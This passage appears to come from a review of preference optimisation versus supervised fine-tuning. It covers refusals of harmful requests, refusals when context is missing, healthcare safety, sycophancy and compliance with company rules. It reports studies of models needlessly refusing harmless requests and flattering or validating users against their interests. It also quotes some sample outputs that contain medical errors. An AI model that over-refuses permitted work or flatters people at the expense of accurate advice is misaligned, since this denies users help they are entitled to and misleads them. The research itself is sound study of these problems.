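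Llama's result is surprising because its pairs explicitly rewarded helpful answers over needless refusals. The design of the harmless pairs made little difference. In comparable runs on the four models, switching from the first design to the second changed B by at most 3 points, and the largest change was an increase in Llama. A fifth model, Fanar, has a direct DPO result only for the first design. As with Llama, both scores rose, with B going from 14.0 after SFT to 30.1 after DPO and H from 90.0 to 97.2.

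SFT alone also produced some of these changes. When refusals made up 20 per cent of the SFT examples, one Llama run reached a B of 32.0 and an H of 95.5, close to Llama's DPO result. But for Qwen 7B, DPO gave a lower B than any of the mixed SFT runs.

Whether the change in Qwen 7B is worthwhile depends on what people ask. If 990 of every 1,000 requests are harmless, DPO prevents about 49 needless refusals, but the model also fails to refuse about 0.3 more harmful requests. A budgeting service would probably accept that trade-off, but a service that answers questions about poisons might not.

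The automatic judge was not accurate enough to measure small differences reliably. On a balanced sample of answers, it scored B at 16.7 and H at 82.0, while human reviewers scored them at 23.3 and 76.7. These errors are about as large as most of DPO's effects, though they would partly cancel if the judge's errors were the same before and after DPO.

### Pairs that mostly reward answering

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, obtained more consistent results with a different mix of pairs. They removed the words that made English prompts harmful, translated the templates, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. In a made-up example, "How do I get ___ through customs?" is harmful if the missing words are a banned drug and harmless if they are a prescribed inhaler. The training data covered 44 languages, and the main test covered 60.

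The researchers first trained a model with SFT on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts, and a large amount of general instruction data. This model then wrote several answers to each safety prompt, and another model labelled them. When a model answered a harmless prompt without refusing, the researchers prompted it to write a refusal to use as the rejected answer.

For Apertus 8B, this produced 58,272 on-policy pairs, of which 91 per cent rewarded answering a harmless prompt. Few pairs involved harmful prompts because the model rarely complied with them after SFT. The DPO loss included a small SFT term on the chosen answers, so the results do not isolate the effect of DPO.

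The next table shows percentages for each instruction-tuned model at the start, after SFT, and after SFT and DPO. The first two columns of figures come from the template-based test. A harmful request counts as answered only if the reply is unsafe, so the share answered does not equal one minus H. OR-Bench is a separate English test of harmless requests that sound risky.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
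|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 |

SFT made three of the four models much safer, but they also refused more of the harmless look-alikes. DPO then made all four refuse fewer look-alikes, while their harmful answers changed little or fell further. Olmo still refused about seven times as many look-alikes as it had at the start.

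The improvement did not always extend to OR-Bench, where DPO reduced refusals in two models but raised them in the other two, almost doubling Olmo's rate. A model trained on one set of risky-sounding but harmless questions may therefore refuse other such questions more often.

Some of the refusals may have been reasonable. A judge model classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, and human raters agreed with only 65 per cent of the harmless labels in the template-based data. Most of the over-refusal caused by SFT disappeared when another judge was used and only full refusals were counted. Many of the replies previously counted as refusals were partial or hedged answers. When someone asks for advice, such an answer might be sensibly cautious or might leave out the information they needed.

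The safety training also damaged mathematical ability. Llama's GSM8K score fell from 84.0 to 67.9 after SFT and recovered only to 68.5 after DPO. A model that gives financial advice would need a separate check of its mathematical ability. As in the Hausa and Arabic work, most of the test requests were not requests for advice.

### Declining when the documents lack the answer

A legal adviser should also decline to answer a legitimate question when it lacks the necessary information. Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026), in *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on 150 questions about Australian law. They gave the model each question twice, once with the right passage and once with a passage from an unrelated document. This test is much closer to actual advice because the model has to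 answer legal questions from supplied documents.

The researchers first used a prompt that told the model to answer from the passage or give a fixed sentence saying that the context was insufficient. The model declined 87.3 per cent of the time when given the wrong passage, but also 53.2 per cent of the time when given the right one.

They then trained the model with DPO on 1,918 other questions, each with two preference pairs. The correct answer was preferred to the fixed refusal when the question came with the right passage, and the preference was reversed when it came with the wrong one. Because the refusal was the better answer in half the pairs, the model could do well only by checking the passage.

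| Passage supplied | Declined with prompting alone | Declined after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53.2% | 1.5% |
| Wrong | 87.3% | 99.3% |

DPO clearly worked here, but the comparison makes prompting look worse than it was. When Maniyar and colleagues removed the instruction about refusing, the model almost always answered from the right passage. With the wrong passage, it seems to have said in its own words that the information was missing 79 per cent of the time, and invented or assumed an answer the rest of the time. If so, the simpler prompt worked better overall than the one with the instruction, though not as well as DPO.

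The wrong passages were also easy to recognise, because the researchers picked them at random from unrelated documents. Real search errors are harder to spot. When the team's ordinary search system fetched four passages for each Australian legal question, 39 per cent came from the wrong document, often because legal documents use similar language. Franzone and colleagues set a harder test by removing the passage with the answer and leaving related ones in place.

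Maniyar and colleagues also tested the whole system with passages it had found itself. The similarity between its answers and the reference answers rose from 0.848 to 0.866, but the system had both better search and DPO, so the gain may not be due to DPO alone. The similarity score compares the meaning of words and does not check whether the answers state the law correctly. The researchers also do not report how often the system declined to answer.

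The experiment did not include an SFT comparison. SFT on the chosen replies would have shown the model the same correct answers with the right passages and the same refusals with the wrong ones, so the model might have learned when to answer and when to refuse just as well.

### Repeated rounds for healthcare assistants

Organisations could also keep correcting an assistant after release. Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, tested this idea on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

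1. The model answered about 8,200 healthcare prompts.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as accepting the request, responding with caution, or refusing.
3. The researchers used the labels to train the model with KTO, which needs no pairs, and then with DPO.
4. They compared the KTO and DPO versions and started the next round from the one with the better combination of safety and helpfulness.

The harmless prompts included questions such as how doctors decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Many of the harmful prompts asked for help with misconduct, such as falsifying patient records. The study only partly concerns advice to patients.

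In the first round, each model judged its own answers. On the test set, the safety score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.63 to 0.71. Meditron is a version of the same model with extra medical training. Its safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 after DPO, the largest gain of the four models, but its wrongful refusal rate also rose, from 0.17 to 0.79.

Meditron's safety score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that refused every request would have scored about 0.78. About 78 per cent of the prompts were harmful, and refusing any of these earned full marks.

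The wrongful refusal rate counts cautious replies to harmless prompts as well as refusals, and a doctor might prefer some of those cautious replies. Meditron's rate of 0.79 shows that it had mostly stopped giving direct answers to harmless questions, but not how often it refused to answer.

Further rounds worked better for Llama 3.2 3B. Its safety score on a validation set rose from 0.65 after the first round to 0.84 after the fifth, though its wrongful refusal rate also rose, from 0.08 to 0.14. The model scored its own answers for safety, and its scores agreed fairly well with those from GPT-4o-mini.

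For Meditron, the effect of DPO depended on the judge. The researchers repeated the five rounds with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, both in its original form and after SFT on labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table compares the KTO and DPO versions in the fifth round.

| Judge | Safety: KTO | Safety: KTO, then DPO | Wrongful refusals: KTO | Wrongful refusals: KTO, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron itself | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
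| Original Llama 3B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3B after SFT | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

When Meditron judged itself, DPO slightly reduced wrongful refusals. With either outside judge, DPO increased both safety and wrongful refusals. Each judge also scored the results in its own row, so scores from different judges are not directly comparable. Compared with GPT-4o-mini, the original Llama judge overcounted wrongful refusals and the further-trained one undercounted them.

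Nghiem and colleagues found that KTO generally did better than DPO, perhaps because they had to discard many DPO pairs that failed a check. They did not test an SFT-only version, so the study cannot show whether preference training was necessary. They also argue that the right balance depends on the service: wrongful refusals may frustrate patients who use a triage assistant, while almost no unsafe compliance is acceptable in a tool that supports clinical decisions. In their method, developers set that balance with a single number, which gave safety 60 per cent of the weight in these experiments.

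## Can it improve a model's tone without making it flatter people?

Training on preference pairs can make a model warmer or more polite, but the model can also learn to agree too readily, because warm answers often agree with the user. In one direct comparison, DPO made answers slightly more comforting than SFT did, but some answers lost medical content. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accurate or useful advice. The best evidence from open models suggests that most of it is already there after SFT, though many researchers blame preference training.

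### Why tone suits pairs

The advantage of comparing answers over writing them is clearest for tone, because judging tone takes no expert knowledge. Tone also varies by degree, and a comparison shows a difference in degree better than a single example does.

A pair can also keep the content constant and vary the tone. For example, two answers might both advise the 62-year-old against putting all her savings into one share, but one begins "That would be reckless" and the other begins "I can see why it's tempting, but I'd worry about your retirement." If the rest of the text is the same, DPO or IPO trains mostly on the tone, just as it would train on the number in the paracetamol example.

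Real preference pairs rarely separate warmth from agreement. If the warm answers in a dataset also tend to agree with the user, a developer cannot tell from the labels whether raters preferred the warmth or the agreement. To train for warmth alone, the developer needs pairs in which raters preferred a warm correction to both a cold correction and warm agreement.

### Comforting worried patients

The pairs in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* come from real exchanges between patients and doctors on a medical website. For about 50,000 of them, GPT-4o mini rewrote the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust. It also rewrote the doctor's reply to soothe that emotion, and was instructed to keep the original information.

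The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the soothing replies, using SFT, DPO or KTO. DPO and KTO also used the doctors' original replies as bad examples. Another language model, specialised in emotion, scored the answers for empathy, comfort and reassurance. The table gives the average of those scores, along with BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text.

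| Training | Emotional support | Overlap with doctor's reply | Overlap with soothing rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| None, but prompted for emotional support | 0.64 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 37.7 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 | 44.5 |

DPO scored highest for emotional support, but only 0.03 above SFT, and prompting the model without any training did as well as SFT. DPO's answers overlapped less with the doctors' replies, as expected, since those were the rejected answers. But they also overlapped less with the soothing rewrites, which were the chosen ones.

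Overlap is a poor measure of accuracy because a correct answer in different words scores badly. The published examples are more informative. One patient described burning and pins and needles in his feet and asked whether the nerve damage could be reversed. The SFT model suggested neuropathy, a visit to a neurologist, a scan of the spine and two possible drugs. The DPO model offered sympathy, an appointment and unspecified treatments, and told him not to worry.

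Another patient feared that he had caught HIV when a condom broke, although he had tested negative several times over three months. The DPO model said it was proud of him and would prescribe antiretroviral drugs. A chatbot cannot prescribe anything, and these drugs prevent infection only if a person starts them within about three days of exposure. The SFT model also made a mistake, saying that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV.

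The researchers suggest that DPO taught the model less medicine because both answers in each pair already contained the medical knowledge. This fits how the margin works, since it depends on how the two answers differ. The model learned to comfort people well from these pairs, but it learned medicine badly. An advisory service could add pairs in which both answers are equally soothing but only the preferred one includes the medical facts.

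No patients or doctors rated the answers, and the study did not test whether the models agreed with patients who were wrong.

### Polite financial advice

Das, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Fin-Ally*, trained models to discuss money politely. They built 1,417 conversations from threads on Reddit and other finance forums, on subjects such as shares, loans and tax. After SFT on these conversations, they trained the models with DPO on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written and two financial experts had checked. The preferred answers were polite and accurate, and the rejected ones contained sarcasm, stereotypes or misleading claims.

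A separate classifier scored the politeness of the models' answers. In the results below, each model received extra context about what the user probably wanted.

| Model | Politeness: SFT | Politeness: SFT, then DPO | BLEU-1: SFT | BLEU-1: SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.8 | 45.3 | 37.7 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.7 | 43.3 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.2 | 52.0 | 28.3 | 29.0 |

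Politeness rose by 7 to 14 points with the extra context and by 8 to 10 points without it. Das and colleagues say that DPO also consistently raised BLEU, but BLEU-1 fell in five of the six comparisons, often by about half. Other overlap scores rose, so the fall may partly reflect longer answers.

None of these scores measures whether the financial advice was right. One answer from the Mistral model with DPO was polite but false. It stated that when a share is listed on two exchanges, the second acts as a backup for the first. The paper does not include the SFT model's answer to the same question, so the error may not be due to DPO.

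The pairs also differ in both tone and accuracy. If a rejected answer is both sarcastic and misleading, a model can learn to avoid the sarcasm but not the misleading claim. The warm reply that urges the 62-year-old to go for it would probably pass as polite.

The published loss also leaves out the reference model, so if Das and colleagues trained with that formula, their method was not standard DPO.

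### Warmth can cost accuracy under SFT too

SFT can also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 real user messages to chatbots and rewrote the replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the messages and rewritten replies, using only SFT.

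The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, so these are large increases.

The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions, 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. People who seek advice are often worried and often have the facts wrong, so the models' average error rate on plain questions understates the risk.

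As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, seems to have caused the warm models' extra errors. The usual checks would mostly not have revealed the problem, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only the smallest scored much lower on a test of general knowledge.

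The study did not test DPO or IPO. Training on preference pairs in which the worse answer warmly agrees with a mistake could in principle do better, but none of these tone studies tested this directly.

### Why people blame preference training

The case against preference training is that if raters choose flattery, training on their choices should produce more of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to earlier findings that both people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers.

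There is some evidence that preference datasets favour flattering answers. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in personal advice, used GPT-4o to label pairs of preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three public datasets. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rejected ones. They also made suggestions instead of giving clear guidance slightly more often, in 58 per cent of cases compared with 54 per cent. The preferred and rejected answers did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's view of the problem.

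DPO can amplify even a 5-point gap. The odds of validation are 1.24 times as high among the preferred answers. If the answers differed in no other way, the formula that Pan and colleagues derived would multiply the model's odds of validating by 1.24 with β = 1, and by about 9 with β = 0.1. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution.

AI judges can have the same bias. In one test from a later study, researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model pick the better of two answers to people's personal problems, then trained it on its own choices. After this training, it endorsed users' actions slightly more often, though the increase was within the margin of error.

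### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Yang and colleagues tested three open model families whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B went through DPO and then reinforcement learning. SmolLM3 3B went through APO, a related preference method.

The researchers used three tests, and a higher score on each means more sycophancy. In the first, a user disputes the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the score measures how often the model abandons a correct answer. In the second, a user describes their background and opinions and asks which of two positions the model supports; a score of 50 per cent would be neutral. The third averages four measures from ELEPHANT, including how often the model validates the user or avoids direct guidance.

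| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
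| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The SFT models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained models. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In personal advice, scores rose most between the base model and the end of SFT, by 27 to 35 points.

The results are less favourable to DPO than these totals suggest. All four increases were among the six comparisons that involved DPO, and three were in Olmo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test. Across those six comparisons, scores rose by an average of 1.7 points. The 92 per cent figure also understates the increase in Tülu 3's agreement with opinions. Its score rose from 35 to 42 points above the neutral score of 50, so SFT accounted for 83 per cent of the final excess.

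The Olmo result also does not fit well with the earlier experiment in which an Olmo 3 model wrongly agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. The two studies used different tests, and results on one kind of sycophancy often do not carry over to another. Even so, DPO seems to have made the Olmo family somewhat more sycophantic, though it did not create the problem.

Reinforcement learning can also increase flattery. In Olmo 3, it raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, far more than DPO had.

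Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly samples of the training data produced it. SFT and preference data produced the pattern to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In each model family, the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly were all SFT datasets.

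This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because DPO depends on the gap within each pair, not the average. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones, which is the pressure critics of preference training describe. In Olmo 3, artificially strengthening the pattern barely increased sycophancy, so its data scores are less reliable.

The study shows when sycophancy appeared in three training recipes. It cannot show what DPO would do with other data, because the data and the method changed together at each stage. It also cannot rule out an indirect effect of preference training. Much of the SFT data was written by frontier models that had been through preference training themselves, so some of the sycophancy may have come from those models' raters.

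We can also infer little from these results about closed models, which are much larger and whose training data are secret. Flattery might increase much more than it did in these projects if a company built pairs from its users' approval, or decrease if the company told its raters to penalise it.

### Training against flattery

Preference pairs can penalise flattery as well as reward it. Cheng and colleagues first measured how much 11 models flattered users. On general requests for advice, the models validated the user's feelings 72 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for people who answered the same questions. When the researchers presented a conflict from each party's point of view, in 48 per cent of cases the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong.

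They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO. For each question, they checked whether the human answer had, for example, validated the user. If it had not, they used a model's answer that did not validate the user as the chosen answer and one that did as the rejected answer. If it had, they swapped the two. They trained separate versions against validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, and one against all three.

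The first three columns of figures below show the difference between each model's rate and the human rate on general advice, in percentage points, so zero means the model matches people. The last column covers statements that contain unsupported assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and shows how far the model is from leaving the assumption unchallenged 50 per cent of the time. The untrained model's figures come from the full datasets and the others from held-out parts of them.

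| DPO against | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing | Leaving assumptions unchallenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | +59 | +73 | +30 | +32 |
| Validation | −12 | +36 | +27 | +11 |
| Indirectness | +6 | −4 | +18 | +29 |
| Framing | +53 | +67 | +32 | +35 |
| All three | +38 | +11 | +19 | −15 |

DPO worked well against validation and indirectness, and training against one also reduced the other. It failed against framing, which is worrying because a model can be blunt and unsentimental and still give the 62-year-old terrible advice if it accepts her assumption that technology shares always recover.

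The model trained against validation overshot, validating people's feelings only about 10 per cent of the time, less than half the human rate. That would be a poor result for someone who has just lost a parent. Three of the four versions also could no longer give a simple verdict on who was in the wrong for most prompts. The fourth, trained against indirectness, told both sides they were in the right 75 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent.

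Part of the success may come from changes in phrasing. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, and it was instructed to count "Here are some steps you can consider" as indirect and "Here's a plan moving forward" as direct. A model can learn to swap one phrase for the other without giving clearer advice. The validation measure has a similar weakness, because it counts ordinary sympathy, such as "I'm sorry to hear this", whether or not the advice that follows is sound.

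The researchers did not train an SFT version on the chosen answers, so their results cannot show whether the pairs were necessary.

### Considering the other people involved

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, measure something closer to the harm, which is how often a model endorses what the user did or plans to do. Their method, PlurPO, builds pairs by considering the people whom the user's actions might affect:

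1. A frozen copy of the model lists these people and picks the three most relevant. For a researcher who wants AI to write their reviews of conference papers, it picked the papers' authors, the organiser in charge of the reviews, and the researcher's partner.
2. The model in training writes ten answers. It writes some normally, some from the viewpoint of each affected person, and some after retelling the problem as another person might.
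3. The frozen copy labels each answer as endorsing or criticising the user, then judges whether the user and each affected person would accept that position.
4. An answer that everyone accepts becomes the chosen one, and an answer that anyone vetoes becomes the rejected one.

The researchers ran three rounds of this, using DPO with an added SFT term on the chosen answers. For their main model, Qwen3 8B, they report how often it endorsed the user, counting only answers that clearly endorsed or criticised them. On general advice, this share fell from 83 to 49 per cent, close to the human figure of 50 per cent. When users said they intended to cause harm, it fell from 52 to 3 per cent.

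Most answers to general questions took no clear position, so these percentages hide a good deal. Converting them to numbers of answers, out of about 1,000 prompts in each test, gives a different picture:

| Source of answers | General advice: endorsed | General advice: criticised | Harmful plans: endorsed | Harmful plans: criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 95 | 20 | 80 | 73 |
| Qwen3 8B after PlurPO | 137 | 145 | 24 | 831 |
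| People | 190 | 193 | – | – |

On general advice, the trained model openly endorsed more users than before, but the endorsement percentage fell because it also criticised seven times as many. The improvement is much clearer for harmful plans, where endorsements fell by more than two thirds and the model almost always objected.

The close match with people on general advice is also partly due to tuning. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their settings to match the human endorsement rate on a separate sample of the same kind of question. Endorsement was 83 per cent after one round of training, 70 per cent after two and 45 per cent after three, before a final correction step. It would probably have kept falling with more rounds.

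Plain DPO did not work. When the researchers removed the SFT term while tuning the method, the model still endorsed users in 80 per cent of its clear answers. That figure fell to 57 per cent with the weight they chose for the term, and to 33 per cent with a larger weight. They did not try SFT alone on the chosen answers, which might have achieved much of the same effect.

DPO also failed with pairs based on the positions people took in their own answers. By the end of training, the model ranked every pair correctly and the loss was close to zero. Yet it endorsed users in 89 per cent of its clear answers to general questions, no better than before. This is probably because the model seldom criticised anyone before training, so few pairs could have a critical answer as the chosen one. PlurPO avoids this problem by prompting the model to answer from other people's viewpoints.

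As a side effect, those viewpoints led the Qwen model to answer some harmful plans as if it were a character in the user's story, for example by describing its own hurt feelings. It did this for 27 per cent of harmful plans before the final correction step, and an extra round of training reduced that to 5 per cent.

PlurPO could also make models too critical. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, it cut the share of users faulted by the forum whom the model cleared from 75 to 34 per cent. The model's verdicts were better overall, but it also blamed more users whom the forum had cleared. Before training, another model, Granite 4.1 8B, already matched the human rate on general advice, and training moved it away from that rate. Phi-4 lost 4 to 5 points on instruction-following after training on general advice or harmful plans, while the other three models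 showed no significant loss.

Prompting needed no training but was less effective. Asking the untrained Qwen model to consider the people affected and respond objectively cut its endorsement rate from 52 to 13 per cent for harmful plans and from 83 to 68 per cent for general advice.

PlurPO is best suited to conflicts between people, because its preference pairs depend on someone else having a reason to object. The 62-year-old's plan mainly endangers her own retirement. A simulated spouse might veto an answer that encouraged her, but if she lives alone, the only person left to simulate may be the woman herself, who is already keen to buy.

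## Does it make a model follow an organisation's rules?

Preference optimisation can make a model follow an organisation's rules more often, but there is little direct evidence. In one early experiment, IPO after SFT improved adherence by 5 to 7 points, but the model also invented more content. SFT alone has taught a housing chatbot to handle questions in a way that company lawyers helped define. No training guarantees that a model will follow a rule every time, so important rules also need checks outside the model.

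### How company rules differ from general safety

General safety covers harms such as violence and hate speech, which nearly all developers want to prevent. An organisation's rules are more specific to it. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with eight invented organisations. The health provider's assistant may give clinic locations and emergency contacts, but not a diagnosis or a dose. The bank's assistant may state published rates but not recommend an investment, and the car maker's may not mention other manufacturers.

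An organisation's rules can forbid an answer that is harmless or even good. Telling the 62-year-old to put her savings in a named index fund might be sound advice, but it breaks the rules of a bank that forbids its assistant to recommend specific securities. Other rules require certain questions or content, such as a request for consent before moving a customer to a private channel. A model cannot learn these rules from general safety training.

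The simplest approach is to put the rules in the model's instructions, but this works badly for prohibitions. Choi and colleagues tested it on seven leading models of 2025. The models handled at least 97 per cent of plainly permitted requests correctly, but only 13 to 40 per cent of plainly prohibited ones. When the researchers disguised the prohibited requests, for example as hypothetical scenarios, the figure fell to 3 to 21 per cent. A reply to a prohibited request passes only if the model refuses, so a model that avoided the forbidden part and helped with the rest would probably fail.

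### From a written rule to a preference pair

A rulebook needs a lot of work before it can be used as training data. In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) worked with IBM's business conduct guidelines, which contain 306 policies in 46 pages. They argue that training on the raw text would teach a model the vocabulary of the rules but not how to apply them. They therefore extracted the policies and wrote short scenarios that complied with a policy, broke it, or lacked the information needed to decide. They then used language models to write many more. Their demonstration used SFT, but compliant and non-compliant versions of the same situation are also good material for preference pairs.

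Suppose a bank has this rule: "Explain investment risks in general terms, but do not recommend a specific security. Offer an appointment with an adviser." The chosen answer to the savings question might be "One share would tie your retirement to a single company. I can't recommend particular investments, but I can book you an appointment with an adviser." The rejected answer might be "One share would tie your retirement to a single company. The Northgate World Fund would spread the risk, and you can buy it in our app."

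The two answers differ only in the recommendation and the offer of an appointment, but training on this pair alone could teach the model to avoid discussing investments altogether. A second pair could keep the same chosen answer and use "I can't discuss investments" as the rejected one, since the rule allows general explanations. In a third pair, the customer could ask what the Northgate fund charges, with the published fee as the chosen answer and a refusal as the rejected one.

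The rejected answers should also contain the mistakes that models make. Choi and colleagues found that when proprietary models failed on disguised requests, they refused at first and then gave the forbidden content in 61 to 65 per cent of those failures. A useful rejected answer might therefore begin with "I can't recommend particular investments" and then recommend a fund.

### IPO and SFT at Sprinklr

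Three researchers at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software, tested IPO on rules of this kind in June 2024. For *Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots*, they took 880 customer-care conversations from a dataset of fake chats and listed rules the agent had followed in each. For every reply that followed the rules, GPT-4 wrote a version that clearly broke them. This produced 8,457 examples.

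In one example, a bank customer asks about a monthly fee and reports a fault with online messaging. Under one rule, the agent must ask what type of account the customer has, without demanding personal data. The chosen reply explains that the bank may waive the fee and asks about the account. The rejected reply asks for the last four digits of the customer's social security number. It is also shorter and less friendly, and it doesn't mention the waiver, so a model trained on this pair learns more than the privacy rule.

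The team trained Mistral 7B Instruct with SFT on the chosen replies, then with IPO on the pairs. They used GPT-4 to compare replies from two models and classify whether one was better, both were acceptable or neither was. Each cell in the table gives the SFT model's score followed by the IPO model's, in per cent.

| Comparison | Adherence to rules | Naturalness | Avoiding invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
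| One round of SFT v the same, then IPO | 70.4 v 76.9 | 47.7 v 65.5 | 95.8 v 92.8 |
| Two rounds of SFT v one round, then IPO | 69.2 v 74.2 | 50.6 v 64.6 | 94.7 v 91.4 |
| SFT v the same, then IPO on a feedback set | 72.3 v 79.4 | 58.1 v 76.4 | 98.2 v 93.3 |

Both models in the second row had two rounds of training. IPO was still 5 points ahead on adherence and 14 points ahead on naturalness, so extra training alone does not explain its advantage. The team also reports that IPO without any SFT beat SFT by similar amounts, and that IPO did slightly better than KTO.

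For the third row, the researchers ran the SFT model on conversations it had not trained on. They kept the cases where GPT-4 preferred the original reply and used the model's reply as the rejected one. An organisation could do the same with mistakes that its staff find in live conversations. However, the IPO model learned from conversations that the SFT model never saw, and the researchers did not try further SFT on them.

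These percentages come from head-to-head comparisons, so they don't measure the share of replies that kept every rule. The two scores in a cell usually add up to well over 100, so the scoring must give both models a success when both replies are acceptable. A model's score also depends on its opponent, which is why the same IPO model scored 76.9 for adherence in the first row and 74.2 in the second.

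The paper gives the difference in invented content as about 1 point, but its own table shows 3 to 5 points. In the feedback round, the shortfall from a perfect score rose from 1.8 to 6.7 per cent. A bank might not accept more invented fees or procedures in exchange for a more natural style.

The chosen replies may be part of the cause. In the fee example, the chosen reply names a bank product and gives a menu path in the bank's app, though neither appears in the rules or the customer's question. The rejected reply is vaguer. Pairs like this could teach a model to supply details it has no way of knowing.

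Real staff replies have the same weakness. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) checked 2,760 replies by support staff at the technology company T-Tech against the documents and customer records available to its AI agent. They could fully verify only 75 per cent of the factual claims. The staff were often right, but they could see records that the agent could not.

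### How far the Sprinklr result goes

The experiment supports adding IPO to SFT, but it cannot show that IPO is better than DPO, because the team did not test DPO. They chose IPO because they believed its inventors, Azar and colleagues, had shown that it generalises better than DPO, but the inventors had tested IPO only on toy problems.

Another weakness is that GPT-4 both wrote the violations and judged the results, so the IPO model may have learned to avoid violations of the kind that GPT-4 writes and easily recognises. Real violations are often less obvious than a request for social security digits. No compliance officer or customer rated the replies. The paper also does not give the number of test replies, so readers cannot tell how much of a 5-point gap could be due to chance.

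The SFT models may have been a weak baseline. Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁴, 250 times the rate for IPO and 25 times a common rate for SFT. Rates this high are more common when developers train only a small set of added parameters, and the researchers do not say whether they did this. If they trained the whole model, SFT at a lower rate might have closed some of the gap. The researchers also work for a company that sells such bots, although this gives them no obvious reason to favour IPO over SFT.

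Evidence on DPO for explicit instructions is mixed. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of a small language model, says that contrasting good and bad answers teaches a model the constraints in an instruction, and cites length limits as a case where this worked. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), DPO did worse than SFT when the rejected answers were ones that failed the stated constraints. The paper suggests that these answers may have satisfied some of the constraints, so DPO also made partly correct text less likely. The same problem could arise with an organisation's rules if a rejected answer breaks one rule but follows six others.

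### Housing law with SFT alone

Madani, Bagalkotkar and colleagues (2024) used only SFT in *A Recipe For Building a Compliant Real Estate Chatbot*. Most of them work for Zillow, an American property company, and they wanted their chatbot to comply with two US laws against discrimination in housing and credit. One danger is steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from an area because of characteristics such as race or religion.

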